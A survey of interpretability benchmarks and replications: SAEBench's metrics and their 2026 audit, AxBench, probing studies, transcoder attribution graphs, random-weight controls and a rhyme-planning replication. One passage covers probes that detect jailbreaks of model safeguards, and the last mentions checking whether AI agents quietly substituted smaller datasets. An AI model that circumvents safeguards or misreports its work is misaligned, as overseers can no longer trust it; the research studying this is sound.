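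Neither reconstruction quality nor sparsity depends on whether a latent means anything. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent, and it would then reconstruct everything perfectly with one latent active at a time while explaining nothing.

Rewarding sparsity can also make latents harder to interpret. Suppose one latent responds to words starting with S and another responds to the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can activate one fewer latent by leaving the first off for that word and using the second to represent both the word and its first letter. Researchers call this feature absorption. The "starts with S" latent then responds to most words starting with S but misses an arbitrary few, so its label is misleading.

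### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) released a beta version of SAEBench, a common test suite, in December 2024. A full version followed in March 2025, and the paper describing it, *SAEBench* (2025), appeared at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The team trained more than 200 SAEs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs covered seven designs, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and a range of L0 values. To make the comparison fair, the team trained every SAE on the same data in the same order.

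The suite has eight metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text using the SAE's reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent well enough to predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can identify a labelled concept |
| Feature absorption | How far other latents take over the job of latents for a word's first letter |
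| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes hazardous biology knowledge but little else |
| RAVEL | Whether swapping latents changes one fact about a city or person and leaves others alone |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted association |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one category leaves other categories alone |

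Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts the results. Visitors can compare SAEs on any metric, but there is no overall ranking. Karvonen and colleagues argued that combining the metrics would require arbitrary weights and hide trade-offs.

Sparse probing starts with labelled text, such as biographies marked by profession. Researchers encode each text with the SAE and average each latent's activation over the words. They find the k latents whose averages differ most between, say, nurses and everyone else, and train a logistic regression on those latents alone. The score is the regression's accuracy on new biographies. High accuracy with k = 1 means a single latent picks out nurses fairly well. SAEBench uses 35 such tasks from five datasets.

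SCR tests whether an SAE has separated two concepts that tend to occur together:

1. Train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. It learns to rely partly on gender.
2. Use a separate gender probe to find the n latents that contribute most to predicting gender.
3. Set those latents to zero.
4. Test the classifier on biographies that include female professors and male nurses.

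The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

SCR = (A_deleted − A_biased) / (A_fair − A_biased)

Here A is accuracy on the balanced biographies, and A_fair is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the bias. If the biased classifier gets 60% right, deletion raises this to 75%, and the fair classifier gets 95%, the score is (75 − 60)/(95 − 60), or about 0.43.

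TPP extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. The researchers train one probe for each of several professions, such as accountant, dentist and filmmaker. They delete the latents most relevant to dentists, measure how much accuracy each probe loses, and repeat this for the other professions. The score is the average loss for the intended probe minus the average loss for the rest. If deleting the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other probes' by 3, the difference for dentists is 0.17. An SAE scores badly if it spreads "dentist" over hundreds of latents, because deleting a few of them has little effect, or if it uses the same latents for dentists and accountants.

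### Where reconstruction misled

Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from Russian nesting dolls, gave the clearest case of a good SAE that looked mediocre on the old metrics. An ordinary SAE only has to reconstruct an activation using its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE must also do so using just the first part of it, and training minimises the sum of the errors:

Σ_m ‖a − â_m‖²

where a is the activation and â_m is its reconstruction from the first m latents. One version uses the first 2,048 latents, the first 8,192 and all 32,768. The early latents have to work without the later ones, which encourages the SAE to keep general concepts there instead of splitting them among more specific latents.

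With 65,000 latents and L0 in the usual range, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, but did best on SCR, TPP, RAVEL and absorption, and best or nearly best on sparse probing. As dictionaries grew, most designs got worse on SCR and absorption, while Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR and got only slightly worse on absorption.

The advantage often disappeared when L0 exceeded 200, and the SCR advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that such a small model doesn't represent professions and similar concepts well enough for the test to work.

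Results could also change with the training recipe. In the December beta, the original ReLU design seemed to show relatively little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues improved its training, it had the most absorption of any design. They attributed the earlier result to a large number of dead latents, which never activate. A shared test could not have prevented that mistake because the fault was in the SAEs, not the scoring.

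### Comparisons with simpler methods

SAEBench was mainly for comparing SAEs with each other, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks. In early 2025, three groups investigated whether SAEs were worth using when a simpler method would work.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs and other methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. It drew concepts in sets of 500 from the published labels of Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote responses that included it, and the Gemma models wrote ordinary responses for contrast. Methods that learn from labels trained on 144 examples per concept. The detection test also included difficult negatives, which used a related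 word in a different sense.

One of the simplest competitors was difference-in-means. It averages the activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The researcher detects the concept in new text by measuring how far the activations point along w, and steers the model by adding a multiple of w to the activations.

For steering, a language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which gives low grades more weight. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any 0 makes the score 0. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

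Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection, and it outperformed SAEs on both tasks. The comparison was demanding for SAEs because the other interpretability methods learned from labelled examples of each concept, while the SAE relied on a latent whose automatic label might be wrong.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervision to choose and label the latents, and found that SAEs then came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. Arad's team had already reported that choosing latents better closed most of the gap between SAEs and simple methods. Together these results make it hard to argue that SAE latents are intrinsically bad for steering. But SAEs were attractive partly because they need no labelled examples, and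 supervised selection gives up some of that advantage.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing as a fairer test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe trained on a few of them should need less data and be more robust than one trained on raw activations. The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

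Kantamneni and colleagues also guarded against a common statistical error, in which someone tries dozens of SAEs, reports the best test score, and beats the baseline by luck. They imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and then uses it on the test data. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes in the quiver and compared the results.

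With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, since the baselines had all the data they needed, so they made the tasks harder:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
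- They tested eight tasks on altered inputs, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

SAE probes gave no average improvement under any of these conditions. On the altered inputs they often did worse than logistic regression, partly because they used irrelevant latents. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, one of which responded to materials in scientific experiments. Keeping just the most relevant latent improved the probe's score on the altered text by only 0.024, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

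The results were considerably more negative than those in an earlier post by the same team. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may poorly predict performance on the tasks researchers care about, the concern that motivated SAEBench.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on new kinds of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). They had hoped that a probe using only a few SAE latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better, with nearly perfect results, and took little compute to run. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

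These critics worked in the field themselves. Neel Nanda, who had led the study of modular addition, co-wrote SAEBench, the probing study and the DeepMind post. The critics' experiments are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a concept that someone has already named and labelled. They are weaker evidence against using SAEs to find concepts nobody thought to look for, because training a probe requires labels for the concept.

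### CE-Bench and SynthSAEBench

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) tried to improve the tests in *CE-Bench* by scoring interpretability without a language model as judge, because a judge's answers can vary and may be biased. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects, with opposite content in each pair. In one pair, the first story describes a supercomputer that solves every problem it is given, and the second describes a "Null Device" that cannot add two numbers.

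CE-Bench runs both stories through the language model and the SAE and averages each latent's activation over each story. The contrastive score comes from the latent that differs most between the two stories. The independence score comes from the latent whose combined activation on the pair is furthest from its average over all pairs. The final score is

C + I − 0.25S

where C is the contrastive score, I is the independence score and S is the sparsity measure. The stories are fixed, so the same SAE always gets the same score.

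Gulko and colleagues compared the result with SAEBench's interpretability scores for 48 SAEs. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.71. That figure is inflated because they chose the weight of 0.25 to maximise agreement with SAEBench on the same 48 SAEs. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55. They also left out Matryoshka SAEs, for which they had no SAEBench scores, so CE-Bench has not been tested on the design whose merits were most disputed.

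Gulko and colleagues treated SAEBench scores as ground truth, but those scores are themselves a proxy for interpretability, so CE-Bench's agreement with them can't show that either benchmark measures it. CE-Bench can still serve, as they suggest, as a repeatable filter during development that takes little compute. However, its score for each pair of stories depends on at most two latents out of thousands, so an SAE could score well even if most of its latents were meaningless.

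Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, took the approach of planting the answer. They replaced the language model with a program that generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a direction in a space of 768 dimensions, and an activation is a weighted sum of the features that are present:

a = Σ c_i d_i + b

where d_i is the direction of feature i, c_i is its strength (usually zero) and b is a constant. With far more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, as they seem to in trained networks. The program also arranges many of the features in trees, so that "golden retriever" could appear only when "dog" does, and makes some features tend to occur together.

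The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for real language models probably also have too few. One score is the average similarity between the directions of the latents and those of the true features they are matched to. Another, F1, measures whether latents activate at the right times by combining precision (how often the feature is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the feature is present).

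Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but did best on both scores, as they had on several SAEBench metrics. The best F1 for Matryoshka SAEs was about 0.88, below the 0.974 average for logistic regression probes trained with the correct labels, even though the data was built to suit SAEs.

Matching Pursuit SAEs showed that reconstruction can be a badly misleading measure of how well an SAE recovers features. They select latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains unexplained. They reconstructed the activations better than any other design but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features, the other designs reconstructed less accurately, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed more accurately and recovered the features less well, because they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps. No experiment on a real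 language model could have established this, because nobody can list a real model's features or adjust how much they overlap.

Like *Pando*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that failure in an easy setting is informative. The argument is more persuasive here because a damaged model can't explain the failure. A good score is harder to interpret, because real features may not be linear directions, and nobody knows how many features to simulate or how much they should overlap. The data also contains no language, so it can't test whether a person would understand a latent.

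### The 2026 audit

By 2026, SAEBench had become the standard suite for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin, who had helped write SAEBench, tested whether its metrics worked. He examined five of the original metrics and a later addition, sae-probes, which replaces the original five datasets with 113 from Kantamneni and colleagues and tunes each probe more carefully.

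Karvonen and colleagues had required every metric to be reproducible. Chanin ran each metric five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, which controls choices such as the test examples. Any difference between a metric's five scores was therefore noise. If s is the standard deviation of those scores, the difference between the scores of two SAEs tested once each has a standard deviation of s√2. With only five runs to estimate s, a difference has to exceed about 3.93s to be significant at the usual 95% level.

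| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.025 | 0.04 |

For TPP with ten latents, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. Automated interpretability scores varied less than critics had feared. When Chanin kept the choice of latents fixed, leaving mainly the language models' answers to vary, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002, so the variability that CE-Bench was designed to remove was already small.

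A metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench's artificial data and adapted three SAEBench metrics to it. Chanin then compared the metrics' rankings with how well each SAE's latents matched the true features. Sparse probing did reasonably well, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 for single features the SAE was large enough to learn and for combinations of them. But with 16 latents, nearly every SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, so the scores barely separated the SAEs even though some had recovered the features much better than others.

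TPP's correlation at ten latents was −0.03, no better than chance. SCR's was 0.65 at ten latents, but −0.64 at 500, where better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Chanin also built a perfect SAE by copying 4,096 of the true features into it. Even at ten latents, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

These results depend partly on the artificial data. On three variants with different settings, TPP's correlation was between 0.65 and 0.77. Each of those trials used only nine SAEs, including four that should be easy to rank because one was perfect and Chanin had deliberately broken the other three. SCR's correlation among the trained SAEs ranged from 0.90 on one variant to −0.10 on another. The evidence shows that neither metric is reliable, but it doesn't show that TPP is always uninformative.

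The most damaging evidence came from real training runs. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and tested them at 28 points during training. A sound metric should generally rise as an SAE learns. But with ten latents deleted, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, in one case by 0.065 per billion training tokens, which is twice the smallest reliable difference. With 50 or more deleted, both SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs.

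Chanin treats 10 latents as the standard setting, but Karvonen and colleagues presented their main results with 20. Using 20 latents does not fix either metric. SCR still fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs, and TPP scores still varied by 36% of their average between reruns.

Sae-probes performed best among the metrics of SAE quality. Its scores were steady, rose with training and clearly separated the four SAEs. Chanin attributes this to its much larger set of tasks and carefully tuned probes.

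However, SAE researchers usually compare SAEs that differ less than BatchTopK and Matryoshka do. For a harder test, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, using three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the effect of the setting from random variation. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were RAVEL's overall score and sae-probes with one and five latents. Even for sae-probes with one latent, the setting accounted for only 27% of the variation in scores. For SCR at ten latents, it accounted for 9%, and a different version scored highest with each of the three seeds. Rankings from different metrics agreed moderately when the SAEs were very different (an average correlation of 0.44) but hardly at all when they were similar (0.08).

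Reconstruction error was the most discriminating metric, though its weaknesses were the reason for building SAEBench. The Matching Pursuit SAEs had shown that precision alone does not make it a good guide.

Sae-probes also cannot detect faults in an SAE's decoder. An SAE consists of an encoder, which determines which latents are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. Chanin shuffled a decoder so that its directions no longer matched their latents. The SAE's score on sae-probes stayed at 0.881, and its sparse probing and automated interpretability scores barely changed, because all three metrics use only the encoder. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004 and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. Dropping SCR and TPP, as Chanin recommends, would leave RAVEL as the only one of the six metrics that can detect such a fault.

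### Claims that relied on the failed metrics

SCR and TPP scores no longer support a paper's claim that its new SAE design is better. The design may still be better, but showing this would require other metrics. The evidence is weakest in papers that tested a small change with a single training run, because the differences in most SAEBench scores could have been due to chance. Repeating the evaluation with new seeds wouldn't be enough, since SAEs vary from one training run to the next. Researchers have to train several copies of each SAE.

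SAEBench's main finding, which favors Matryoshka SAEs, holds up better than SCR and TPP, two of the metrics behind it. The finding is still supported by RAVEL and sparse probing, which did much better in the audit, and by absorption, which Chanin did not examine. SynthSAEBench also supports it, using data with known features. That data contains the kind of hierarchy Matryoshka SAEs were designed for, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same overall pattern when they varied the depth of the hierarchy. The size of the advantage is less certain, because Karvonen and colleagues had singled out SCR and absorption as the metrics that separated designs most clearly, with margins of 30–40%. SCR was also half of their evidence that larger dictionaries made most designs worse.

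The audit also has limits. Chanin measured changes during training on only one language model, and the test against known features relied on a benchmark Chanin had co-written. The four closely related Matryoshka SAEs had much shorter training than the others, and more training might have made them easier to tell apart.

SAEBench is evidence both for and against the idea that common standards speed up progress. Its public code and fixed settings let one researcher find faults that would have been hard to spot if every team had used its own tests. But the full version had been out for more than a year by then, and anyone who used SCR or TPP to choose between designs in that time may have kept the wrong one.

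## Joint projects between laboratories and the turn to replication

Shared code made Chanin's audit of SAEBench possible, and it can also standardise research without ranking anything. Laboratories that use the same software, models and feature dictionaries can check and extend each other's findings even if they don't agree on a score. Several laboratories worked this way in 2025, and a 2026 workshop tried to make replication a recognised kind of research.

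### An agenda with 29 authors

Sharkey and colleagues' January 2025 review of open problems had 29 authors from 19 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Tel Aviv University. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their views on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences and warned that individual authors might not share all of them.

Sharkey and colleagues thought that researchers had too often mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. Some convincing explanations had turned out to be false, and different methods had explained the same behaviour differently. Their basic test was whether an explanation makes good predictions about the network. Researchers can use an explanation to predict what will happen when they disable a component, to find inputs on which the model will fail, or to replace part of the network with a handmade copy, as Cammarata's team did with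 the curve neurons. The most demanding test is whether the explanation serves a practical purpose better than other methods do, on tasks not chosen to suit it. Researchers had rarely tested interpretability tools this way, and when they had, the tools had not proved consistently useful.

Biologists can cross-check results easily because so many of them study the same few species, such as fruit flies and mice. Sharkey and colleagues pointed out that interpretability researchers had not agreed on an equivalent. They wanted an open network that needed little compute and was typical of many others, with public training data and several copies trained from different random seeds. GPT-2 and the modular-addition transformer met only some of these conditions. If researchers settle on a network that is too simple, they may develop methods that never work on the models whose safety matters.

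### The five-organisation project

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. The researchers replicated and extended a method that Anthropic had used earlier that year to study its model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method produces an attribution graph, which traces how a model arrived at its next word for a single prompt. It relies on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reproducing what they read:

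z = f(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the MLP's input, ĥ is the predicted output, and f stops the values in z from going below zero. As in an SAE, most values in z are zero, and each value is the activation of one feature. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder also contribute to the output of later MLPs.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe a software library for building and testing these graphs. The procedure has five steps:

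1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active.
2. Hold the attention patterns fixed, along with the model's scaling of its activations. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of earlier contributions, so the library can calculate the direct effects exactly instead of estimating them.
3. Add an error node wherever a transcoder's prediction differs from the MLP's real output.
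4. Remove the nodes and connections with little influence.
5. Group similar features, label them, and test the explanation by changing their activations.

Anthropic's researchers had studied the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggested that the model worked out the state first. Hanna and colleagues found the same step in Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set California features to ten times their original value. The model's top answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. When they suppressed features for Spanish in another test, the model finished a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan in English.

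These are good signs that the features do what their labels suggest, but the changes were large, and Hanna and colleagues did not compare them with equally large changes to random features. Two of the library's four authors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, had also worked on the original method, so the separate implementations by EleutherAI and Goodfire are more independent evidence that the method works outside Anthropic. Goodfire used its implementation to study the greater-than task in GPT-2.

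The replications mostly produced sensible graphs, but Lindsey and colleagues also reported serious failures. For example, transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. Earlier research had suggested that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, much as Nanda's modular-addition network did. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain separate features for different combinations of numbers, like entries in a lookup table. The graphs may predict each answer correctly without showing the pattern behind all of them.

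Each graph also covers only one prompt. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but researchers must compare many graphs to learn how the model adds in general. In many other cases, so much of the influence came from error nodes that the researchers could not trace the important circuits.

### The replacement score

The project measured this last problem with the replacement score, the share of influence in a graph that comes from the words of the prompt instead of from error nodes:

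R = I_words / (I_words + I_errors)

If the words account for 7 units of influence and the errors for 3, the score is 0.7. When the researchers removed a feature to simplify a graph, they moved its contribution into an error node, so a graph that was easier to read usually scored lower.

*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes how four teams divided the work of building and comparing eleven types of transcoder. Cross-layer transcoders generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters. Some per-layer designs included a skip connection, a direct linear route from the MLP's input to its output. In GPT-2, the skip connection reduced the reconstruction error but did not raise the replacement score, perhaps because it also passed on errors from earlier layers.

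The researchers then tried fine-tuning a set of these skip transcoders. They replaced all of GPT-2's MLPs with the transcoders at once and trained the transcoders to bring the resulting predictions closer to the original model's. They measured the gap with KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
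| Unexplained variance (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.230 |
| Replacement score (higher is better) | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The transcoders imitated GPT-2's predictions much better, but slightly less of the influence in their graphs came from the prompt. The researchers dropped the idea because of this lower replacement score, although the fall was only 0.018 and they gave no margin of error. A team that judged transcoders by KL divergence would probably have adopted it. Neither number shows which set of features is closer to what GPT-2 computes. Even without a leaderboard, the project needed a proxy metric to decide which designs to keep.

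In the project's closing section, Nanda and Lindsey warned that benchmarks can mislead researchers whose real goal is to measure understanding. They suggested tests with verifiable answers, such as a set of models with hidden knowledge of varying complexity. AuditBench followed a similar plan the next year.

### What the shared tools make easy to study

By August 2025, people had made more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, where making one requires no code. The site offered two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and Lin noted that prompts for the newly added Qwen model were limited to 64 tokens. The circuit-tracer library also runs on Google Colab's free GPUs, but only Gemma-2-2B fits in their memory. Researchers with their own hardware can study models of up to 14 billion parameters, as long as someone has trained a transcoder for every MLP layer.

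Training transcoders takes a lot of computing power and storage. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that saving the activations for a billion tokens from every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model would take over 130 terabytes. Researchers can avoid saving them all, but it is much easier to use transcoders that have already been trained. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope includes per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, and Hanna and colleagues released others for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

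Gemma-2-2B also appears in MIB, SAEBench and AxBench, which makes it perhaps the closest thing the field has to a standard research organism, like the fruit fly in biology. It is open and takes little compute to run, but Google has not published its training data or a family of copies trained from different seeds, both of which Sharkey and colleagues wanted. Researchers seem to have settled on it largely because tools for studying it already existed.

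With nnsight, a library for reading and changing activations, circuit-tracer can load any language model from the Hugging Face website, but it runs more slowly and still needs transcoders. The related National Deep Inference Facility (NDIF) lets researchers run experiments on its servers instead of their own, and Hanna and colleagues planned to connect circuit-tracer to it. In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) combine tools for different stages of a study into one pipeline, which they tried out by reproducing two established studies.

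The tools also make some questions easier to study than others. Because circuit-tracer holds attention patterns fixed, its graphs cannot show why a head attends to one word and not another. But much of Wang and colleagues' explanation of the Mary-and-John task concerned how the S-Inhibition Heads cause the Name Mover Heads to attend to "Mary". Someone who started with an attribution graph would take this part of the mechanism for granted. Other researchers had proposed an extension to cover attention, but as of August 2025 nobody had reproduced it on open models.

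### Explanations of untrained networks

Agreement between laboratories is weak evidence if they share a method that finds explanations everywhere. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for chance matches. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, call an explanation a "dead salmon" if a method produces it when no relevant mechanism exists, as in a network with random weights.

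They collected examples from probing, saliency maps, circuit discovery and causal analysis. They also cited Heap and colleagues' finding that sparse autoencoders extract seemingly interpretable features from transformers with random weights. Conmy and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2023, when older circuit-finding methods produced seemingly good circuits in networks the team had reset.

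A network with random weights still produces different activations for different words, so a probe can learn that activations produced by "terrible" tend to come from bad reviews, and an SAE can find a feature that responds to a particular word. A person or a language model could label that feature accurately, even though the network had learned nothing. A good score for automated interpretability, one of SAEBench's metrics, is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned.

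Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + n) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of copies and n is how many do at least as well as the trained network. If 7 out of 100 do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The test can use as few as 20 copies, and cheaper versions randomise only part of the network or shuffle the labels.

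They applied it to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, using probes trained on 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer predicted whether a review was positive much better than guessing. But no layer's probe accuracy was statistically distinguishable from that of the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the randomised copies. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already available in the representations of individual words, but the probes' accuracy was not evidence that BERT had learned to compute it there.

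Several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, and a random control does not solve this problem, which Méloux and colleagues consider the deeper one. Networks often contain redundant mechanisms, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, so a high score for one explanation does not rule out others. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit, with margins of error. They also warn that a benchmark based on practical usefulness can still reward "dead salmons", or spurious explanations, if it has no random control.

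### The 2026 Reproducibility Challenge

BlackboxNLP cited the dead-salmon findings when it announced its 2026 Reproducibility Challenge. Participants choose a published paper and test it under one or more of four themes:

- **Baselines:** tune the competing methods properly, add simple or random ones, and see whether the reported advantage remains.
- **Ablation:** remove parts of the method to find out which ones produce the result.
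- **Generalisability:** try other models, tasks or software, such as nnsight and NDIF.
- **Benchmarking and evaluation:** use different metrics, or ask people whether the results are useful in practice.

The organisers welcomed negative results. In its call for a related special track, BlackboxNLP said such incremental work is usually hard to publish, and asked for papers of up to six pages with random baselines and effect sizes. BlackboxNLP (2026) scheduled the workshop for 28 October in Budapest. There seems to be no published overview of the challenge's results yet.

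One study written for the special track has appeared in revised form. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested one of the best-known results from attribution graphs, that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Anthropic's researchers had found that after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. When they activated the features for a different word in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time.

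Jacopin used four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, six public sets of cross-layer transcoders and one consumer GPU. The main tests covered seven combinations of model, transcoders and rhyme. In all seven, activating a rhyme word's feature was effective at only one position, as in Haiku. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme, and activating the feature at the line break had no effect. The new word became likely enough to change what the model wrote in only two combinations, where its probability reached 48% and 85%. Random features also had their greatest effect at the end of the prompt, though it was far weaker, so the position alone was not evidence of planning.

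These prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the models little to plan, so Jacopin also had them write a whole line. In Gemma-2-2B, activating the feature for "around" at the line break made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines. The number of lines that ended in the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but this count included lines that simply repeated "around" at the end. Without them, the number rose from 17 to 23, a difference that could easily be chance and so gives little support for planning.

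Jacopin's strictest count, which excludes every line containing "around", falls from 17 to 0. Jacopin takes this to mean that the intervention removes rhymes the model would have produced anyway. But only 17 of the altered lines lacked "around", so a count of zero among them is weak evidence.

Jacopin also ran a test on the same model that needed no transcoders, replacing all the activations at the line break with those from an almost identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could again be due to chance. This result is stronger evidence against a plan at the line break because it does not depend on having found the right features.

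Jacopin presents the result as limiting where the original finding applies, not refuting it. Haiku is far larger, and Hanna and Ameisen have reported that rhyme planning grows stronger with size in Qwen3 models. Anthropic also found features differently, by working backwards from a finished line. Jacopin searched for features that promote a rhyming word, and this method tends to find ones that make the model write the word immediately.

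According to Jacopin, no tool could build attribution graphs for these transcoders on consumer hardware. But Hanna and colleagues had built such a tool for Gemma-2-2B, using a set of transcoders that Jacopin also used. They recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for that model, and Jacopin's has 16. A closer replication may therefore have been possible for at least one of the four models.

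Jacopin had to guess some of the settings because Anthropic had not published how strongly it activated the features. These choices affected the results. In one combination, using a different feature changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Jacopin also found that earlier code had read activations from the wrong place and reported three rhyme features as active when they were inactive. The first version of the study used only 20 lines per condition. After a workshop reviewer asked how small an effect it could detect, Jacopin reran the experiment on a larger scale and only then discovered that the injected word was moving to the start of the line.

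### Replications and leaderboard scores

A leaderboard varies only the methods, while a replication like Jacopin's changes the model and the tools to test whether a particular finding still holds. MIB can show that one circuit finder outperforms another on the Mary-and-John task, but a higher score would not have revealed that the apparent evidence for planning came partly from repeated words. Jacopin's replication, however, can't show whether cross-layer transcoders are better than other tools for studying poetry.

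A score can also be repeatable even if the explanation behind it is not. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports that sentiment remained predictable from activations even though the directions extracted from different samples of text agreed only weakly. A leaderboard for prediction would record success in every case, even though each sample would give a different answer about which direction represents sentiment.

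Scores are not always repeatable. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), running the same code on a different GPU changed several AUROC scores by up to 0.21, so the paper reports averages over many configurations. A leaderboard that scores each entry once would not show this kind of variation.

Replications are slow, and their failures are hard to interpret. Jacopin's negative result could be due to the size of the models, the quality of the transcoders or the search for features, and separating these causes would take more experiments. AI agents may eventually do some of this work. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a trial in which AI systems received the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and had to design and run experiments to reproduce the claims. The evaluation covers how the systems used data, whether they tested causal claims with real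 interventions, and whether they substituted smaller datasets without saying so.

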